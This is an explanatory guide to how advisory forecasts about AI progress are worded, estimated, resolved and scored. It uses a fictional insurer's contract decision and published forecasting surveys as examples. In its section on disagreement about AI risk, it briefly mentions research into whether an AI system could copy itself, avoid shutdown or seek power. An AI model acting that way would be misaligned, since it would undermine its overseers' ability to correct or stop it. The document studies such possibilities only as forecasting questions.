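# Forecasting AI and technology developments for organisations: how advisory forecasts are built and checked

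## What an advisory forecast is and who provides it

An advisory forecast is an estimate of how likely a future event is, which one organisation (the provider) gives another (the client) to help it make a decision. Providers include consulting firms, online platforms, expert panels and, increasingly, companies that sell AI forecasting systems. Their clients are businesses, public agencies, foundations and investors. Ordinary expert advice is often general, but an advisory forecast gives a probability for a defined event with a deadline, so anyone can later compare it with what happened.

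### One commission, from worry to score

Take an insurance company that has to decide, in April 2026, whether to sign a three-year contract with an outsourcing firm that will maintain its software. The price assumes that people do the work. If AI systems can soon do a week of programming reliably on their own, the insurer will overpay for the second half of the contract, and would do better with a shorter term or a clause that reopens the price. (The insurer and its probabilities are fictional; the measurements of AI are real.)

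The provider starts by writing a precise question. "Will AI get good at coding?" is too loose, so the provider looks for something that a third party measures. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a figure called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the hours a human professional would need. The provider can then ask whether METR will report, by 31 December 2027, a model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours at 80% success. The provider also writes resolution criteria that specify which publication counts and what happens if METR changes its tests.

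The provider next makes the **estimate**, which here is 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the best 80% time horizon at 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. Reaching 40 hours would take nearly five doublings in twenty months, or about one every four months. The 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, though perhaps faster recently, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked.

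When new evidence arrives, the provider makes an **update**. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Fewer than four doublings now remain, and one every five months would be fast enough. The provider raises its forecast to 40%, and the insurer, which has not yet signed, decides that the reopening clause is worth paying for.

In January 2028 somebody reads METR's results and rules yes or no. This ruling is the **resolution**. If the criteria turn out not to fit what happened, the question is annulled and has no outcome. Once the question is resolved, the **score** measures how far the stated probabilities were from the outcome. The 40% forecast scores better than the 25% forecast if the answer is yes, and worse if it is no.

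### Why a number can be checked

Suppose the insurer had instead paid for a report that concluded "AI will transform the sector". That conclusion has no date, measure or stated level of confidence. Its author could claim to have been right if outsourcing prices halved by 2029, or if the outsourcing firm only added a chatbot to its help desk. One executive could refuse the contract and another could sign it, each thinking they had followed the advice.

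A probability of 40% on the METR question leaves much less room for interpretation. A single outcome still cannot prove the forecast wrong, since things with a 40% chance happen quite often. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be refuted that way. Checking a provider therefore takes many forecasts, which can be judged on two qualities.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) sets the standard that a system that says 80% has to be right about eight times in ten, across hundreds of resolved questions. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A provider can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate. For example, if a quarter of software suppliers raise their prices in a typical year, a provider who answers 25% for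 every supplier will be well calibrated, but the forecasts will not help an organisation choose between suppliers.

That 25% is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Forecasters usually start from one, but someone has to decide which events count as the same kind. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, faced this choice in a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which an institute offered prizes in 2000. One had been solved by the time he discussed the question in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His interviewer suggested a rate of one in about 25 years. Mayland objected that the problems were much older than the prizes, about a century on average by his rough count, so they were being solved much more slowly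 than that rate implied.

### The tournament behind the trade

Much of this practice goes back to a tournament run in the early 2010s by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Teams put probabilities on geopolitical questions. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania led a team that was over 50% more accurate than the control group, according to an IARPA programme manager. Good Judgment, the team's commercial successor, quotes the manager in its advertising. Tetlock and his collaborators called the most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", a name that now also covers top performers on Good Judgment's public forecasting site. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites later research in which the original group stayed accurate for several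 years, which is hard to explain by luck. However, skill at forecasting geopolitics does not guarantee skill at forecasting AI.

### Who provides forecasts, and what the client receives

**Superforecaster firms.** Good Judgment sells access to a network of nearly 200 superforecasters. Clients can pose their own questions and receive probabilities with a written commentary, according to Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services*, or send staff to a training workshop. They can also subscribe to FutureFirst, which provides daily probabilities on more than 70 questions of general interest, samples of the forecasters' reasoning, and a data feed for subscribers' own models. The subscription suits a bank that watches many risks at once, but it suits the insurer only if FutureFirst already covers a question close to its own. Good Judgment advertises "unmatched accuracy" and says it has beaten all head-to-head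 competitors, but both claims come from the company selling the forecasts.

Metaculus runs a public forecasting platform that anyone can use and that has, by its own count, more than 11,900 resolved questions. From that record, the company can identify its most accurate users and hire them out as Pro Forecasters. The client explains its problem, works out the questions with Metaculus staff, and receives forecasts with reasons. According to Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters*, the Pros forecast a season of respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, revised their figures as avian influenza and measles emerged, and reported monthly. They also produced an eight-page report for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, on the budgets of two American science agencies.

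Metaculus also offers private instances, copies of the platform inside the client's organisation where employees make the forecasts. The insurer's engineers know its software better than any outsider. They may also have views about whether outsourcing should go ahead, which a private instance does not remove.

**Expert panels.** The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. The panel has 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. The institute calls the surveys monthly, but the first opened in June 2025 and the eighth closed in May 2026, so they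 have come roughly every six weeks.

For many quantities, a panelist gives three figures: a middle estimate, a low one with a 25% chance that the outcome falls below it, and a high one with a 25% chance that the outcome exceeds it. Panelists also write out their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. The institute asks some questions more than once. In spring 2026 it repeated one from the first survey, about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

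LEAP publishes its results, so a client can read them without paying. The client can also suggest questions, but LEAP may not ask them. The results show the range of expert opinion, including disagreement that a single figure would hide. When experts were asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the quarter with the highest forecasts said more than half and the quarter with the lowest said less than a tenth.

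A panel can also work for one client. METR (2025), for example, ran a pilot with the institute that asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, and how this would affect society. Such answers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens.

**Trend analysts.** Epoch AI, a research group, tracks quantities that drive or reflect AI progress, such as the computing power used to train a model. For leading models, that has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to figures cited by Sarma and colleagues. Epoch also builds models that project such trends into the future. Clients mostly get evidence from this kind of work, in the form of a trend and its rate of change. The client or another provider still has to turn that trend into a probability about a particular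 contract.

The newest providers sell forecasts from AI systems, which are language models with added search, tools and research instructions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The system answered 7%, with reasons and 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the question was read. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could share a mistake, and nobody will know before 2040.

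Price sets these products apart. By the same blog's estimate, a team of human superforecasters would take weeks over such a question and charge tens of thousands of dollars. In November 2026 FutureSearch's *Forecast any outcomes or decisions* listed a price of $0.25 to $5 per question. Preseen, which was still in early access in July 2026, takes a question with a deadline, returns a probability in fifteen minutes and then keeps revising it, according to Agarwal, who invested in the company. Mantic, a London company, targets business and political leaders who worry about supply chains or competitors' moves. UKTN (2025) reported an example question, whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz before 2027.

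All three companies make large claims. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported that Mantic said its technology could rival elite superforecasters. FutureSearch advertises second place among 284 entrants in one contest for AI systems and 22nd among 550 on another ranking, which shows how much a standing depends on the contest. Accuracy aside, such systems mainly deliver an estimate at these prices. The blogger had to make the question about colds more precise himself, and he will probably have to judge the outcome in 2040, if anyone does.

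### Why AI is an awkward subject

Forecasting developed around elections, wars and economic figures. AI progress is harder to forecast, partly because it can overtake a forecast almost at once. Late in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems) made up of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the same institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the answers. A reader cautioned in a comment there that the set held 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them.

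The data series are also short. METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, and so few years of data can fit more than one trend. Sarma and colleagues write that AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend holds, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent faster pace persists. The gap between those dates is about as long as the insurer's contract, though both dates assume success only about half the time, a lower bar than the insurer's 80%.

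Measures can also become less useful as AI systems improve. MMLU, an exam for AI systems in 57 subjects, dates from 2020, when the model GPT-3 scored about 44%. By 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score, and the results barely distinguished the leading systems. Sarma and colleagues find that this problem, called saturation, often sets in within two years of a benchmark's release. A three-year forecast question that relies on such a benchmark may therefore still be open after the benchmark has stopped being informative.

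Some of the events that clients care about most have never happened. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, has no base rate, and no forecaster has a record of predicting it. People also disagree about what would count as AGI. LEAP therefore asks for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists under a written definition. The median expert said 80%. Counting the panelists' answers can settle this question, but the 80% is a forecast of the panel's opinion. A client who reads it as the chance of AGI itself is assuming that the panel will judge correctly whether AGI exists.

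## Turning a client's concern into a question that can be answered

The insurer came to its provider with a worry about overpaying for software maintenance, not a question about time horizons. Somebody had to work out which measurable events would show whether the worry was justified. Later stages do not correct a mistake made here, because even an excellent forecast of the wrong event does not help with the contract.

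### From the decision to the wording

The provider starts with the decision and the options the client actually has. The insurer can sign the three-year contract as it stands, sign for eighteen months, or pay extra for a clause that allows the price to be renegotiated.

The next step is to identify the facts that would make one option better than another. For the maintenance bill to fall, AI systems must become capable of long programming jobs, companies with old and untidy software must start using them for those jobs, and outsourcing firms must pass on some of the saving. Sarma and colleagues divide AI forecasts in much the same way, into those about whether a capability exists, its use in products and workplaces, and its measurable effects on society. The delays between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first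 adopted electricity. Software can spread faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Each fact then needs an indicator, something that a third party publishes or that the client can count itself. It helps to check early whether anyone collects the data. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system about halving the rate of colds by 2040, the response included a warning that the United States does not routinely track colds across the population and that the pandemic had distorted the figures for 2020 to 2026. Even a real halving might therefore be impossible to demonstrate.

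The threshold should be near the point where the client would act differently. The provider chose 40 hours because that is a working week, about the size of job the insurer pays people to do. The deadline should leave time to use the answer, and 31 December 2027 leaves about sixteen months of the contract. The provider also names the source it will use to settle the question, and writes a fallback rule in case that source changes or disappears.

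Finally, the provider tests the wording by inventing odd cases and asking two colleagues to rule on each. For example, METR might publish a central estimate of 38 hours with a margin of error that extends to 70. An AI company might run METR's tests itself and announce 45 hours. METR might publish a result on 3 January 2028 for a model that came out in November. If the colleagues disagree about a case, the provider adds a sentence to settle it. Here the provider adds that only METR's own central estimate counts, and that the result's publication date, not the model's release date, determines whether it is in time.

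### Five questions for the insurer

The provider writes five questions because one cannot cover every step from a capable AI system to a smaller bill. The three firms in the table are the outsourcing firm and two of its rivals.

| Type | Finished question | Source and fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | Will METR publish, by 31 December 2027, a central estimate of at least 40 hours for any model's time horizon at 80% success? | METR's website. If METR changes its tests, the newest version counts. If METR stops publishing before then, the provider annuls the question. |
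| Real use | Of the changes released to the insurer's claims software in October to December 2027, what percentage will an AI system have written without a person rewriting any code? | The insurer's change log, in which the approving engineer records who wrote each change. If more than a tenth of entries lack this record, an auditor examines 200 changes picked at random. |
| Price | By 30 June 2028, will at least one of three named firms offer in writing to maintain the same software to the same standard for at least 30% less than the 2026 price, after inflation? | Quotations that the insurer requests in May 2028. If fewer than two firms reply, the provider annuls the question. |
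| Conditional | If METR publishes a 40-hour estimate by 31 December 2027, will one of the three firms make such an offer by 30 June 2028? | The same sources. If METR publishes no such estimate, the provider annuls the question. |
| Date | When will one of the three firms first publicly offer a maintenance contract that charges per accepted change, with no charge for staff hours? | The firms' websites and press releases. "Not before May 2029" is a permitted answer. |

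The benchmark question has the most independent source but is the least closely related to what the insurer will pay. METR's tasks differ from work on the insurer's twenty-year-old claims system, and a time horizon doesn't account for the people who have to check the code. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review became the bottleneck. A one-paragraph summary is weak evidence, but if the finding holds widely, METR could announce a 40-hour time horizon and the insurer could still need nearly as many people.

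The real-use question covers the insurer's own software, but it gives a one-line correction the same weight as a month's work. The answer also depends partly on the insurer. If its security department bans AI tools, the share will be zero however capable the tools are, so a forecaster has to predict the client's policy as well as the technology.

The price question comes closest to the original worry. It leaves out why the price fell, which could be because of a recession or a weak currency, but the reason hardly matters for the reopening clause. Its main weaknesses are that the client gets the answer two years into the contract, and that a rival may quote a low price to win the customer and then recover the money by charging for extras.

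The conditional question shows whether a METR result would be a useful early warning of cheaper offers, but it needs a second question about what happens to prices if METR publishes no such estimate. A 50% chance of a cheaper offer means little to a client who does not know whether the chance would otherwise be 45% or 10%. Only one of the two questions will ever have an outcome, because METR will either publish such an estimate or not.

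The date question helps the insurer judge how long a fixed price is safe, but a press release does not prove that anyone bought the product. LEAP's question about when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is a better model because it measures actual use. A similar question about outsourcing contracts would suit the insurer better, if somebody published the figures needed to answer it.

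### What the format does to the answer

A yes/no question is easy to score and easy to explain to a board, but it discards information. When the threshold is 40 hours, for example, 4 hours and 39 hours both count as "no". A numerical range keeps that information and lets a client look at several thresholds at once, but the forecaster has to supply at least three figures, and somebody still has to work out which values would change the decision.

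The format of a question may change what people seem to believe. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel for a number, METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, and for a date, when a model would reach 8 hours. For the number, the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. For the date, the median expert gave even odds that a model would reach 8 hours in 2030 or earlier, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the public said 2037.

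The experts' two answers imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December takes a little more than one doubling in eight months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours also takes a little more than one doubling, but the date they gave implies that it will take three or four years. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply. They may also have followed the recent trend when they predicted a number, and thought about everything that could go wrong when they predicted a date. A client who had seen answers in only one format would have no reason to suspect this difference.

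A question about dates also has to allow for events that never happen. LEAP therefore asks whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then in what year this will happen if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave both answers sees a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%), so "AGI by 2050" overstates the forecast. By 2065, the year that experts gave for a 75% chance if it happens at all, the chance rises to 60%.

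### A conditional forecast does not measure an effect

Suppose the provider answers the insurer's question for both cases, putting the chance of a 30% cheaper offer at 50% if METR publishes a 40-hour estimate and at 33% if METR does not. These forecasts do not imply that better AI raises the chance of a price cut by 17 points, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical example, an investment boom has a 50% chance of happening. In a boom, both AI companies and new outsourcing firms have plenty of money, so there is a 60% chance of the METR result and, independently, a 60% chance of a price war that brings a cheaper offer. Without a boom, each chance is 20%. The METR result itself does not affect prices. Across 100 futures, the METR result occurs in 40 (30 with a boom and 10 without), and 20 of those 40 also have the cheaper offer (18 and 2), which is 50%. Of the 60 futures without the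 METR result, 20 have the cheaper offer (12 with a boom and 8 without), which is 33%. The 17-point gap is due entirely to the boom.

Readers can make the same mistake with published forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives LEAP's forecasts for worlds with slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. For American life expectancy in 2100, the figures were 85 and 95 years. According to one of the article's headings, rapid progress "would increase" life expectancy by almost 16 years from today's 79. But a world in which AI advanced quickly up to 2030 probably also had ample investment and no great war, both of which are good for health. Many panelists doubted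 that drugs discovered by AI would make much difference to the three diseases in the near term, and blamed poverty and weak health systems for the deaths. The institute was more careful in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, where it said that such scenarios only "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

For some purposes the distinction does not matter. The insurer cannot influence AI progress, so a METR result that merely tends to accompany cheaper offers is still a useful warning. The distinction does matter when the condition is the client's own choice. If the provider asks, "If the insurer signs, will its software have fewer failures?", forecasters will reason that the insurer would sign only after hearing good reports of the firm. A high probability would then partly reflect those reports and exaggerate the effect of signing. One remedy is to tell forecasters to assume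 that the insurer will decide by coin toss, so that they infer nothing about the firm from the choice.

This complicates the best-known recommendation for making forecasts useful. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. Someone told that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking how the future would differ under different investments, strategies or diplomatic moves, and expect this to happen only if senior people insist on it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, similarly suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. Sarma and colleagues' recommendation is sound, but it requires causal answers, which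 conditional questions provide only with the care just described.

A forecast can also be tied to the client's options without any claim about causes. Suppose the insurer's contract costs $100,000 a month and the reopening clause adds $105,000 in total. If a firm offers a 30% lower price with ten months left, the clause saves $300,000. The clause is worth buying if the chance of such an offer is above 35%, since 35% of $300,000 is $105,000. Providers who forecast 25% and 40% are therefore recommending different contracts. Forecasts of 40% and 60% are further apart, but both support buying the clause, so the insurer has no reason to pay to narrow that gap.

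### How wording goes wrong

Ambiguity is the most familiar fault. The last of the investor Nathan Benaich's nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this prediction came without a definition, although the report grades its own predictions every year. It rated two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. This practice is stricter than most, but it cannot be applied to a term that each reader understands differently.

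Definitions reduce ambiguity but don't always remove it. In its pilot study, METR wanted to know how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. It asked whether "effective compute", roughly computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in an earlier six-year period. METR worked on the definition with the Forecasting Research Institute and other experts, but some participants' written reasons still suggested that they had understood it differently.

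A question is underspecified when its wording is clear but its criteria don't cover some possible outcomes. For example, a question might resolve "yes" if a reputable journal reports that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than human listeners. If a journal reported that the software made fewer errors on business meetings but more on everything else, the criteria would not determine the answer.

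Sometimes the answer to a question can be "yes" for a trivial reason. The literal answer to "Will the US government nationalise an AI lab?" could be yes if the government took over a failing car maker with a self-driving research division, even though the question seems to be about control of a dangerous technology. In other cases, the answer depends on whether anyone makes the effort. When an AI system will beat every human at the video game Angry Birds depends largely on whether any capable team chooses to enter the competition, so a forecast of the date may contain little information about AI.

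A threshold can be so easy or so hard to reach that the question is barely worth asking. The date when AI can do 100% of jobs may depend on a few obscure crafts, and could fall long after the date for 99%. Fast progress can also make a reasonable threshold too easy. In April 2026, the median forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey were between 3 and 4 hours, so a yes/no question about whether it would reach 3 hours by December would have seemed reasonable, but the Mythos result settled that question on 8 May.

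The last fault is the hardest to see, because a question can be precise and still not address the client's concern. A retailer that wonders whether chatbots can replace its customer advisers could ask when a model will score 95% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam. Everyone would agree on the outcome, but the retailer would learn almost nothing about how a chatbot treats an angry customer.

### Why AGI has so many dates

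Questions about AGI combine all these faults, and public debate tends to quote the date without the criteria. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users when a modest kind of AGI would be devised. Around the end of October 2025, their estimate was 17 October 2027. For a stronger version, which the site calls "general AI", it was June 2033. The two estimates came from the same platform at the same time, and they differ by more than five years because the criteria differ.

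The weaker question has four conditions. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a post in which Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, said models had met three of them: a weak form of the Turing test (passing for human in conversation), a test of working out what pronouns refer to, and a good score on the SAT, the American college admissions exam. Only a classic Atari video game remained. Mollick's count is open to dispute because the question also requires that the system saw fewer than ten SAT papers in training, which outsiders can rarely check. If he is right, a date that people quote for the arrival of AGI now depends on when somebody gets a general-purpose model to play the Atari game.

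Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stronger question on another forecasting site, reproduces its terms. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic parts;
- average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject;
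- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

A system that could do all the office work in the world would fail if it could not build the car. It might also fail the Turing test, since a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognise the AI by its polite refusal. On the other hand, every task is short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to run a project for a month. The question resolves as soon as there is a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a vote by the question's author and two experts of his choice, so an eager company could bring the date forward.

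Other definitions give other dates.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | One system passes four modest tests, including an Atari game | October 2027 |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | One system passes four harder tests, including the model car | June 2033 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI system beats nine in ten professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
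| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The dates in the last two rows are 69 years apart, though both come from one survey that Sarma and colleagues cite. Machines that beat people at every task would seem to be able to do every job, so much of that gap probably reflects how respondents react to the wording. Sarma and colleagues also suspect that forecasting platforms produce early dates partly because a question with checkable criteria has to be narrower than the idea behind it, and narrower goals are easier to meet. Definitions affect decisions too. In policy exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

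### When 23% was not a probability

LEAP tries to avoid arguments about definitions by letting its own panel judge the outcome, but this led to an error in one of its headline results. In its first survey, the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

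The panelists had answered a different question, which was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match. Their answers were forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities. Someone who is certain that a candidate will get 55% of the vote thinks the candidate has a 100% chance of winning, not a 55% chance.

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked through it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. A footnote in the report had described yet another question, about the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". Even that differs from the probability of rapid progress, because the panel can be wrong. Take an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and to see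 it mistakenly 20% of the time when progress has been slower. The panel can then choose "rapid" in two ways:

- progress is rapid and the panel recognises it: 23% × 90% = 21%;
- progress is not rapid and the panel gets it wrong: 77% × 20% = 15%.

Her answer should be 36%, although her belief is 23%. The two would differ even if the panel did not lean towards "rapid". If she expected the panel to have a 10% chance of error in either direction, her answer should be 28%.

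The best answer to the question the institute actually asked also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the same expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not, and she has to name one percentage in advance. If the score is the squared gap between her answer and the result, as in LEAP, her best answer is the weighted average, again 36%. If the score were the unsquared gap, her best answer would be 20%, the result she thinks more likely. One belief can thus lead to answers of 20%, 23%, 28% or 36%, depending on the question, the scoring and her view of the panel.

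Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were being asked. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. Others probably had too, since the institute itself had described the question in three incompatible ways.

The institute asks about votes because it wants to measure how accurate its panel is. In 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true, but votes can be counted. The institute also trusts the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. Ezra Karger, its research director, gave the example of a stubborn panelist called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. By asking Bob how his colleagues will vote, the institute can still learn something useful from him and reward him for accuracy. titotal accepted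 the case for questions that can be scored, but replied that one question cannot separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel. A panelist may say 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they expect the panel to vote at random.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its forum announcement to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. But the new wording cannot fix the data, because nobody knows which question each panelist had in mind. The 23% should therefore not go into a client's plans as the chance of rapid progress.

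titotal proposed asking panelists directly for the chance of each scenario, and then asking how the panel will vote. The direct question reveals the belief, and the question about votes can be scored. Bouchard had a further objection that this would not meet. The "slow" scenario already includes robots that load dishwashers in some homes by 2030, while Metaculus users did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Anyone who expected less progress than that had no scenario of their own to choose, and the label "slow" may have nudged them towards faster forecasts. One of the report's authors, who was not speaking officially for the institute, replied that the words "best matching" cover progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some people took the opposite view and thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

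### How much a question is worth

A question can avoid all these faults and still not be worth asking. One way to measure its value is to work out in advance how far each possible answer would move a belief that matters. In the invented boom example, the chance of a cheaper offer is 40% overall. A METR result would raise it to 50%, and the absence of one would lower it to 33%. The METR result also has a 40% chance, so the insurer can expect its belief to move by about 8 percentage points on average (40% of 10 points plus 60% of nearly 7). Even an interesting question is worth much less if its answer would move the belief by only one point either way.

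A client also needs to know whether the movement would change the decision. A fall to 33% would take the insurer below the 35% at which the reopening clause pays for itself. However, METR's answer will not be complete until January 2028, and the insurer has to sign in spring 2026. The insurer therefore has to rely on the forecast when it signs, but it can use METR's answer in a renewal or renegotiation.

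The Forecasting Research Institute used this kind of measure in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people run in April and May 2023. Half were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and half were sceptical. The worried group were all specialists, while nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued and looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

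The two groups hardly converged. The worried group's median forecast of catastrophe went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' predictions of how they would react suggest that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5%, but people may be wrong about how their opinions will change. The institute points out that if one question could settle such a dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

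The questions that mattered most differed between the groups. The worried participants would change their views mainly in response to news about research on keeping AI systems under control, while the sceptics would respond mainly to new lethal technologies or to AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability, which dominate public discussion, would not change either group's views much. People within a client organisation can disagree in the same way. If the insurer's head of engineering wants the short contract and its finance director wants the long one, the provider should ask each of them which result would change their mind, and may well have to write two questions.

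## How the probability is produced

Once the insurer and its provider have agreed on the wording of a question, forecasters estimate the probability. They usually start by counting how often similar events have happened or by extending the trend in recent measurements. They then adjust for the details of the case, and the provider combines several people's estimates into one. AI forecasting systems follow much the same steps in a few minutes.

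### Counting similar cases

The insurer's question about price is whether at least one of three firms will offer by June 2028 to maintain the same software for 30% less. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster finds records of 40 similar contracts, and in two of them the price fell that far within two years. The base rate for one firm is then 5%. If the three firms set their prices independently, there is an 86% chance that none of them makes such an offer (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) and a 14% chance that at least one does. But the firms watch each other and buy the same AI tools, so their prices tend to move together, which lowers the 14% chance towards 5%. The forecaster might then raise the estimate a little because the insurer plans to ask for quotations, and firms cut prices more readily for a customer who is shopping around.

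A forecaster who starts from a count of past cases is less likely to be misled by a persuasive story. Many of the changes people ask about do not happen by the deadline. In a tournament for AI forecasting systems in early 2026, 67% of the yes/no questions ended in "no", according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. In the instructions for its own entrants, Metaculus reminds them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time.

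With AI, past cases may no longer be relevant. All 40 contracts could date from before AI systems wrote usable software. Many events also have no past cases. Suppose no outsourcing firm has ever cut its price by 30%. A forecast of zero would be too confident, so forecasters often use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the chance of an event in the next year at 1 in n + 2 after n years without one. Eighteen years of records give 1 in 20, or 5%. A forecaster who counts only the four years or so since ChatGPT's release gets 1 in 6, or about 17%. Laplace's rule doesn't specify the starting year, which here changes the answer by a factor of more than three.

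Forecasts of AI progress based on base rates have tended to be too low. For example, Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Forecasters disagree about whether such misses come from a flaw in the method or a run of bad luck.

### Extending a trend

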